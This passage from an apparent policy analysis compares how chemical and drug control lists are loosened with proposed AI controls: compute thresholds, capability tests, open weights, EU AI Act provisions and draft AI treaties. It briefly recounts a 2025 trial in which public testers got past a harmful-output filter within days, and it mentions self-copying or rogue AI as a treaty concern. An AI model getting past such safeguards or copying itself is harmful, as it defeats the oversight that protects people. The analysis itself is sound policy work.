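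The objectors gave other reasons. In 2011 Ukraine and Kazakhstan cited a lack of scientific data, and Canada said it had promoted the "safe and controlled use" of chrysotile for over 30 years. Russia, India, Zimbabwe, Kyrgyzstan and Belarus asked for more data in 2017, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 May 2017* (2017). The World Health Organization called the evidence that chrysotile causes cancer "conclusive and overwhelming".

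One general complaint about Rotterdam listings is close to a complaint about permanence. Some opponents said in 2017 that a listing sets off "a process of deselection", in which governments and companies such as grocery chains start avoiding the product. Brazil made a similar complaint in 2025, saying that private certification schemes used listings to justify automatic bans, according to a draft meeting report by the Rotterdam Convention (2025). A supermarket that has dropped a product need not restock it after the treaty entry is removed, so even a temporary listing could do lasting commercial damage. However, one group of countries cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affects pesticide prices or trade.

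No objector in these accounts asks for an end date or complains that a listing could not be undone. The accounts are summaries and may omit such complaints, and a government protecting its asbestos mines might prefer to talk about data. Still, a government could respectably object to permanence, so the absence of that objection over so many years suggests that permanence was not the main obstacle.

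Governments also changed their positions on chrysotile, which shows how a permanent listing could bind a government that no longer supports it. India was willing to accept the listing in 2011 but opposed it in 2017, while Canada moved from opposition to support. If chrysotile had been listed in 2011, India would have needed every other party's consent to remove it.

### Ketamine

Ketamine is an anaesthetic on WHO's list of essential medicines for adults and children. It is also a recreational drug. China regards illicit production as an "increasingly serious" domestic problem and has asked several times for ketamine to be controlled internationally, according to *Ketamine under international law*, a page by GDPO, a drug policy research group at Swansea University.

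China first proposed placing ketamine in Schedule I of the 1971 convention, the strictest, although WHO's experts had advised against any international control. Jelsma (2015), in *The ketamine controversy, continued*, warned that this would badly affect surgery in poor rural areas and in emergencies. China changed its proposal to Schedule IV, the least strict, before the Commission on Narcotic Drugs decided. On 13 March 2015, the Commission postponed the decision to get more information, as Scholten (2015) reported in *Ketamine secured for medical and veterinary use*. WHO's experts reviewed the drug again that November and still recommended no control, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's notice *WHO recommends not restricting ketamine*.

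The opponents' argument was about access to the drug. Transnational Institute's *Extended Fact Sheet on ketamine scheduling* (2015), part of a campaign with 57 endorsements by late February, claimed that placing ketamine in "any schedule" would leave some populations with no alternative anaesthetic for essential surgery. That harm would begin as soon as hospitals ran short, whether or not the listing was permanent. Believing that the entry could never be removed would have raised the stakes, but these opponents did not cite permanence.

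### Exemptions and opt-outs

Rigid terms did lead several governments to opt out of one Stockholm listing. The review committee had expected manufacturers to replace the plastic additive UV-328 in aircraft before its 2023 listing took effect. The manufacturers had not done so, and many countries were waiting for new aircraft that contained it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) recounts that several parties opted out of the entire listing because accepting the aircraft could have put them in breach. These governments needed an exemption for one use, and an expiry date for the whole entry would not have solved their problem.

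Chlorpyrifos, a pesticide listed at the same conference, is a similar case. Many parties said they had no proven alternatives to it for particular crops and pests, and the conference listed it with a long series of time-limited exemptions. These cases fit Koremenos's general point that flexibility helps states agree, but governments wanted that flexibility over particular uses.

### The case for permanence

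The best argument for permanent entries is that an industry needs to win only once. Suppose the makers of a banned chemical have a 10 per cent chance of getting it delisted at each conference. Over ten conferences, or about 20 years, their chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. To keep the chemical listed, health ministries and campaigners would have to win every time, usually with less money.

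If a ban can be reopened, companies could also have less reason to give evidence before it is adopted. Many delegates raised this concern in 2025, when Ethiopia asked for the UV-328 exemption, the first time the Stockholm parties had reopened a listing. They even worried that companies might use the process against competitors. The conference granted the exemption, but only until the end of 2030, and asked for annual reports from any party using it. Its decision also "strongly urges" parties not to seek new exemptions this way again. Chile, however, praised the willingness to adapt.

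This argument is strong when a chemical's makers know more about it than the regulators do and present the same evidence again, but it is weaker when the evidence is new. A treaty's removal rules can separate these cases without making entries permanent. The Rotterdam Convention's removal article, for example, requires information that was not available at the time of listing.

Permanent listing would deny industry the repeated chances that supporters of new listings already have. A senior official told the Rotterdam parties in 2011 that a chemical recommended by the review committee must come back to every conference until they list it. Kazakhstan proposed in 2025 that an unresolved item should drop off the agenda after three ordinary meetings, but the proposal was withdrawn. Fenthion was eventually listed because supporters of listing it could keep trying. If additions can be proposed indefinitely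 and removals cannot, the list will grow even if the proposals are equally sound.

Permanence also protects companies that invest in substitutes. Suppose a factory for a safer chemical costs $60 million and would earn $10 million a year for ten years, but only while the old chemical is banned. If the ban is certain to last, the factory earns $100 million and is worth building. If there is a 15 per cent chance each year that the ban ends, expected earnings fall to about $54 million, which is less than the factory costs to build. However, the investor doesn't need a permanent ban. A ban guaranteed for ten years and open to review after that would support the same factory. Once the factory exists, its owner has a reason to defend the ban whether or not the old chemical is still dangerous.

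The last argument for permanent entries is that they support a norm. If governments regularly debated whether to relax controls on nerve agents, the weapons might seem more acceptable, even if every proposal failed. That is a good reason to keep sarin on the list, and because sarin has almost no peaceful use, keeping it there does little harm. The argument is weaker for an industrial precursor that weapon makers no longer need, since using it to make a weapon would still be illegal after it came off the list.

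The norm argument is weakest when an entry mainly burdens people who are not doing what the norm condemns. Bolivia, for example, sought to have coca leaf removed from the drug schedules for the sake of people who chew the leaf.

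## How an AI control list would age and what current rules allow

A permanent entry for sarin will stay accurate because sarin will be as poisonous in thirty years as it is today. AI models change within months, so the wording of an entry for them could become too lax for some models and too strict for others, and governments would need to correct both errors.

Drafters could define an entry on an AI control list by the computing that went into a model, by what the model can do in a test, or by who may have access to it.

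### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that training compute appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders, such as companies that rent out computers, can verify it. But compute is only a rough measure of danger, and the relation between the two shifts over time.

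Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. Developers' training compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. The table applies both rates to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

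| Years after drafting | Operations needed to match the original 10²⁵ model | Operations used by a developer that began at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

After two years, developers need only about one ninth of the threshold training compute to build a model as capable as the ones that worried the drafters, so the rule no longer covers such a model. By then, a mid-sized developer that started at a tenth of the threshold has crossed it and has to comply.

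The mid-sized developer's model is still a concern by the drafters' own standard. After two years of efficiency gains, training with 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations produces the capability that would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁶ at the old efficiency. The rule is too strict for this model only if that capability has turned out to be less dangerous than the drafters feared, which could well happen. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators who set a threshold as a precaution should expect to raise it as they learn which models are risky. The same capability may also do less harm as society gets better at coping with attacks.

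Other published estimates suggest sudden jumps on top of the steady decline. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size would bring the 10²⁵ model down to 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations at once, without the two years of warning. Heim and Koessler cite another estimate that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations could match an unimproved one trained with 10²⁵. An annual review could keep up with a steady decline but might come too late for a jump.

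As training gets cheaper, regulators have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability, which brings more startups and university groups under the rules and makes them pay for compliance. Raising the threshold would spare these groups but would mean accepting more risk.

The definition of an operation can also become outdated, as it did in the older American limits on computer exports. The AI Act's recitals include the compute used to refine a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because in 2024 it was usually about 1 per cent of the total and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. A developer that moved much more of its computing into later training could stay under a threshold that covered only the main run.

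One alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one always set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. This would keep the rule focused on the leading developers. However, at the growth rate above, the threshold would rise fourfold a year while the compute needed for the original dangerous capability fell. It also would not work for a treaty that caps training, because once every developer obeyed the cap, the largest model and the threshold would both stop growing.

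### Capability tests

A rule could name the dangerous ability directly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives examples such as a system that can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. He suggests that an accurate rule of this kind might never need loosening, because it would cover only what is dangerous. He also admits that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that developers could not get around.

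Suppose an entry covers every model that completes at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. At first the best model completes 20, and the entry covers nothing. A few years later, ordinary models complete about 97 and the most advanced about 99. The test has saturated, meaning that nearly every model gets nearly full marks, so the entry now covers almost the whole industry. Regulators also can't use the scores to single out the most dangerous models for stricter control, because chance alone often produces a gap of two tasks between equally able models.

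The parties could write a harder test, but any new pass mark would take some models off the list and leave others on it. Governments discussing this technical fix would therefore also be bargaining over whose models to remove.

A test can also fail long before it saturates. Heim and Koessler point out that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, and that small changes in how testers phrase a request can greatly affect the result. A low score may mean only that the testers didn't find the right phrasing, and a developer that wants to keep its model off the list has little reason to look for it.

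The same weakness affects tests that governments might use to decide when to loosen a limit. Finke describes a 2025 trial of a system for blocking harmful answers. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours on it, and none got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had accepted the first result as proof of safety, its parties would have relaxed a limit because of a defence that soon failed.

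### Open models

An access control restricts who may use a model or obtain its weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run it. The control loses most of its value when another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, which is the AI version of foreign availability.

Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Some leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so seven months is a rough guide to how long an American restriction might keep a capability scarce. Open models could trail the best Chinese model by some additional months, which the estimate does not measure.

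Governments cannot recall published weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many of these were likely to be public by the time any agreement took effect. The draft agreement in their paper does not try to stop people from using such models, but it prohibits large modifications by banning further training above 10²³ operations. This amounts to a lighter control on something governments can no longer keep scarce.

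Some mistakes in loosening an AI treaty's limits would be permanent. If governments raised a cap on training from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations and regretted it a year later, they could lower the cap again, but the models trained in the meantime would still exist. Scher and colleagues note that governments would then have to control how people run such models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. A chemical treaty has less of this problem, since a factory can stop making the chemical.

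### How quickly a treaty could keep up

The Novichok amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months, from the first proposal in October 2018 to their entry into force in June 2020. Over that period, at the rates used above, the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth of its starting level and developers' training runs grow tenfold. A seven-month lead would disappear in about a third of that time.

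Twenty months was also quick for a treaty, since some pesticides have waited a decade or more to be listed under the Rotterdam Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention's fastest route, for changes that nobody opposes, takes about a year, and efficiency could still triple in that time.

Heim and Koessler recommend that American officials check at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs updating. A conference of nearly every government could not meet that often. An AI treaty that used such a threshold would therefore need a standing body with the power to change it, and the treaty's members would have to decide in advance how far they trusted that body to loosen the threshold as well as tighten it.

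### What the EU AI Act says about loosening

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 already gives the European Commission powers of this kind. Three of its provisions deal with loosening.

Article 7 concerns the list of high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission may delete a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and deleting it would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. To add a use, the Commission must show that the use falls within an area already on the list and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there.

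The second condition for deletion could be hard to meet. Suppose audits found that software for ranking job applicants now discriminated less than human recruiters. Opponents of deletion could argue that the software was fair because the Act required checks, and that protection would fall once the checks ended. The CITES parties face the same problem when a species recovers under their controls. An outdated entry could also help to justify new ones under the test for adding uses, as it can under the 1961 drug convention.

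Article 51 lets the Commission raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within a few months. The aim is for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art", and the article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler criticise this guidance because more efficient hardware makes a given amount of training cheaper but doesn't make the resulting model more dangerous. They add that the guidance omits the main reason to change a threshold, which is better knowledge of which models are risky.

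Under Article 52, the Commission can also designate an individual model as posing systemic risk. After six months, the developer can request a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer can ask again after another six months. The requirement for new reasons resembles the Rotterdam Convention's removal article, but here the developer can start the process itself, whereas under the treaties an exporter has to persuade a government or an international body to act.

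The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so the exact wording of all three articles is in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces part of that text, still gives 2 August 2025 as the starting date for the chapter with Articles 51 and 52. The EU postponed the start of the section on high-risk systems that contains Article 7, so the Commission may have to wait until December 2027 to use its power to delete a high-risk use.

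None of these routes requires unanimity or ratification, so the Commission could loosen a control much faster than most treaty conferences. But the Act is young, and having a procedure does not mean anyone will use it, as the Rotterdam parties' experience with one since 2004 suggests.

### Draft agreements on AI

No AI treaty with a compute threshold exists, but researchers have written drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fear that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction, and they propose the same limit as part of a coalition led by the United States and China. Finke assumes a compute limit and asks how it should end.

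| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10²⁴ operations | Above 10²⁴ operations | Above a limit left open |
| Lighter rules | From 10²¹ | From 10²² | Not specified |
| Regular review | Every year | Every three years | After five years |
| Condition for lifting the limit | Compelling evidence that an international agency can build human-level and superhuman AI safely | None in the draft articles, examples in the paper | To be proposed by a new organisation |
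| If governments cannot agree | Not specified | The limit stays | The agreement ends |
| Notice for withdrawal | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |

According to the summary of Miotti's draft, the parties will need to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. The agency they would set up could adjust the thresholds, or lift the ban if it had the evidence in the table. But a separate article prohibits human-level AI regardless of compute, and the draft gives the agency no power to lift that prohibition. The draft also doesn't specify how governments would vote on a change, and the older treaties suggest that the voting rule is one of the most important details.

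Scher and colleagues would leave that question to very few governments. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Two governments can agree far more easily than 193, but either one could block a change forever. The head of a technical body could change thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

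The 30-day rule allows quick tightening but doesn't make it permanent. If Washington and Beijing stopped agreeing on anything, the limit would return to 10²⁴ and stay there, becoming laxer each year as efficiency improved. Training runs below 10²² operations would need no approval, and if efficiency tripled each year, a run of that size would match today's 10²⁴ model after a little over four years. According to Scher and colleagues, such a run takes about a week on 16 leading AI chips of 2025, which together cost around $500,000. The draft would leave groups of up to 16 such chips unmonitored.

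They also restrict research on AI algorithms, mainly because of this problem. If the restriction worked, efficiency would stop improving and the compute limit would stay accurate for much longer. But the restriction could itself become outdated. Training runs between the two thresholds may use only methods on a whitelist, which is a control list in reverse, because a method is forbidden until someone adds it. Slow additions would delay useful work, since a new method that made models safer would have to wait for approval just like one that made them more dangerous.

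To limit this harm, the draft lets the technical body grant exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, even above the main limit. Either member of the council could veto an exception.

Scher and colleagues want the overall halt to be hard to end. Their draft has unlimited duration, and they count its resistance to short-term pressure as an advantage. A state that withdrew would have to give up its large groups of AI chips or make them unusable. They mention possible conditions for lifting the restrictions: a field of safety research with years of success, an expert consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project. They leave the details open to debate, so a government joining the agreement would not know what it had to achieve before the limits ended.

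### Relaxation conditions

Finke examined nine agreements on arms and the environment, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None contains criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a single state can leave. Some have time limits, such as the 15 years of the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, but these expire whether or not the danger has passed.

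The finding suggests that tying the relaxation of controls to the level of danger would be new in major treaties of this kind, and that AI negotiators would have little experience to draw on. It concerns only ending a treaty, so it does not rule out governments loosening parts of one.

Finke judges possible conditions by whether they track the danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, whether they leave states enough freedom, and whether they have worked before. The first two often conflict. A date is easy to verify but doesn't measure danger. Progress in safety research is a much better measure, but governments could argue for years over whether it was sufficient.

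He also considers relaxing the limit if there have been few AI-related incidents. One public database recorded 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. This condition is seriously flawed because a group that wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. Even if nobody did, a low count would show only that the models allowed under the limit were fairly safe, not what larger ones might do.

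A council of experts could also decide. Its members could estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe. That would address the right question, but governments might disagree with the answer and feel they had given up too much control. They would more easily accept a council with a narrower task, such as certifying that researchers had solved a list of technical problems, though the list would need to include the problems that turned out to matter.

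Finke recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply immediately, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

This proposal reverses the usual default in treaties. Deadlock keeps an entry on the older control lists in force, but here it would end the limit unless the parties at least agreed on an extension. A government that expected to win an unrestricted race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the deadline. Finke also warns that with fixed time limits in general, developers who expect a limit to lapse will use the time to prepare for a rapid restart. As a variation, he suggests letting a chosen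 subset of the parties accept the conditions, which would make it harder for one government to block agreement until the deadline.

If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, then after five years a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model equivalent to one trained with about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the starting efficiency. The limit would in effect have relaxed 243-fold, possibly while the parties to Finke's agreement were still arguing over when to relax it. Finke acknowledges that a compute limit alone would not stop progress.

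He set a shorter withdrawal period than the other drafts because he worries about states outside the agreement. If one of them suddenly acquired enough chips, members would need time to stay ahead. Builders have completed a leading data centre in as little as four months, so he chose four months' notice. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave the clause out.

### Controls that governments withdrew or delayed

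AI rules have a short history, but it includes more loosening than the history of the chemical treaties would suggest. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to notify the American government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that probably no existing model had exceeded that threshold. President Trump revoked the order after about 15 months, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

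The AI Diffusion Rule lasted an even shorter time. The US Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 to control exports of advanced chips to most of the world, along with the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. In May, days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries it treated less favourably.

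The European Union delayed parts of its AI Act instead of withdrawing them. The European Parliament approved the delay in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an information page on the changes, gives the delay as 16 months for the listed high-risk uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The duties for listed uses will therefore start in December 2027, and those for products in August 2028.

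The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives administrative reasons for the postponement in its recitals: technical standards were late, and national authorities had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance, which made the rules more burdensome than expected. The postponement is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone thought the listed uses had become safer.

The same regulation weakened other duties without deleting an entry. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows a new clause on products that other EU laws already regulate. The clause requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where those laws make some of the AI Act's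 requirements unnecessary. As with Article 7, the overall level of protection may not fall.

The EU weakened a duty that was already in force, although the information page also claims that it rolled back nothing of the kind. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The regulation reduced this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding, because the stricter version was a heavy burden on small firms.

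At the same time, the EU's list of banned AI practices grew from eight to ten. The new bans cover systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. As with the Novichok listings, there were identifiable victims, and the recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps as an urgent reason for the bans. A count of banned practices would show two additions and no removals, but it would miss that the regulation also eased many companies' obligations.

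### What these cases can show about a treaty

A president could revoke the American order with a signature because no other government had to agree. Had a treaty imposed the same duty, revoking the order would have put the United States in breach unless it also withdrew from the treaty. The European delay is somewhat closer to a treaty decision, since 27 member states share the law. But they adopt most EU laws by qualified majority together with an elected parliament, and no single government could have blocked the delay.

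The cases show that governments may drop an AI control within months when companies object or the party in power changes. They are weaker evidence of how a treaty would respond to such political pressure. A treaty would not remove the pressure, and a government that could not get a limit changed might leave the treaty instead. Finke gives the example of the treaty limiting missile defences, which had no end date. The United States withdrew from it in 2002, and President George W. Bush said that it hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states.

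The cases also provide almost no evidence about old entries, because governments changed these rules before or soon after they fully took effect, when companies had not yet adapted and no official had spent years administering them. The ratchet claim is about what happens later. CoCom's computer limits may be a better guide, because they lasted for decades and governments raised them only under steady pressure from industry. Not all AI controls have loosened, either, since the EU has extended its export list to more data-centre chips.

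Recent examples support the worry that commercial or military pressure would undo a needed limit in an AI treaty, although none of them involved a treaty. The worry that controls would be hard to remove and would block useful work rests on older lists, most of which cover things that change slowly.

Whether permanence would deter governments from joining is also uncertain. Finke expects them to want a way out, because their views of AI are likely to change faster than their views on most subjects. The governments that blocked asbestos listings rarely gave permanence as a reason. But a ban on asbestos affects one industry, while a limit on AI could affect military power and the growth of a whole economy, so governments may care more about how an AI limit would end.

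The two mistakes would also cause different harms. If governments keep a limit too long, patients might wait years for medicines that better models would have helped to find. If governments relax it too early, someone may train and publish a model that nobody can recall. Scher and colleagues consider the second mistake so much worse that they accept a halt of decades. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is far below the 10 per cent they use as an example would weigh the two differently, and no voting rule can settle that disagreement.

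Governments could reduce both risks by loosening controls in steps they can reverse. They could allow one larger training run in a monitored facility, keep the weights there and test the model before deciding whether to raise the general limit. The exceptions in the draft by Scher and colleagues would permit something like this for medical research. If the model turned out to be dangerous, its operators could reverse the step by deleting it, unless someone had already stolen a copy or the model had already caused harm.
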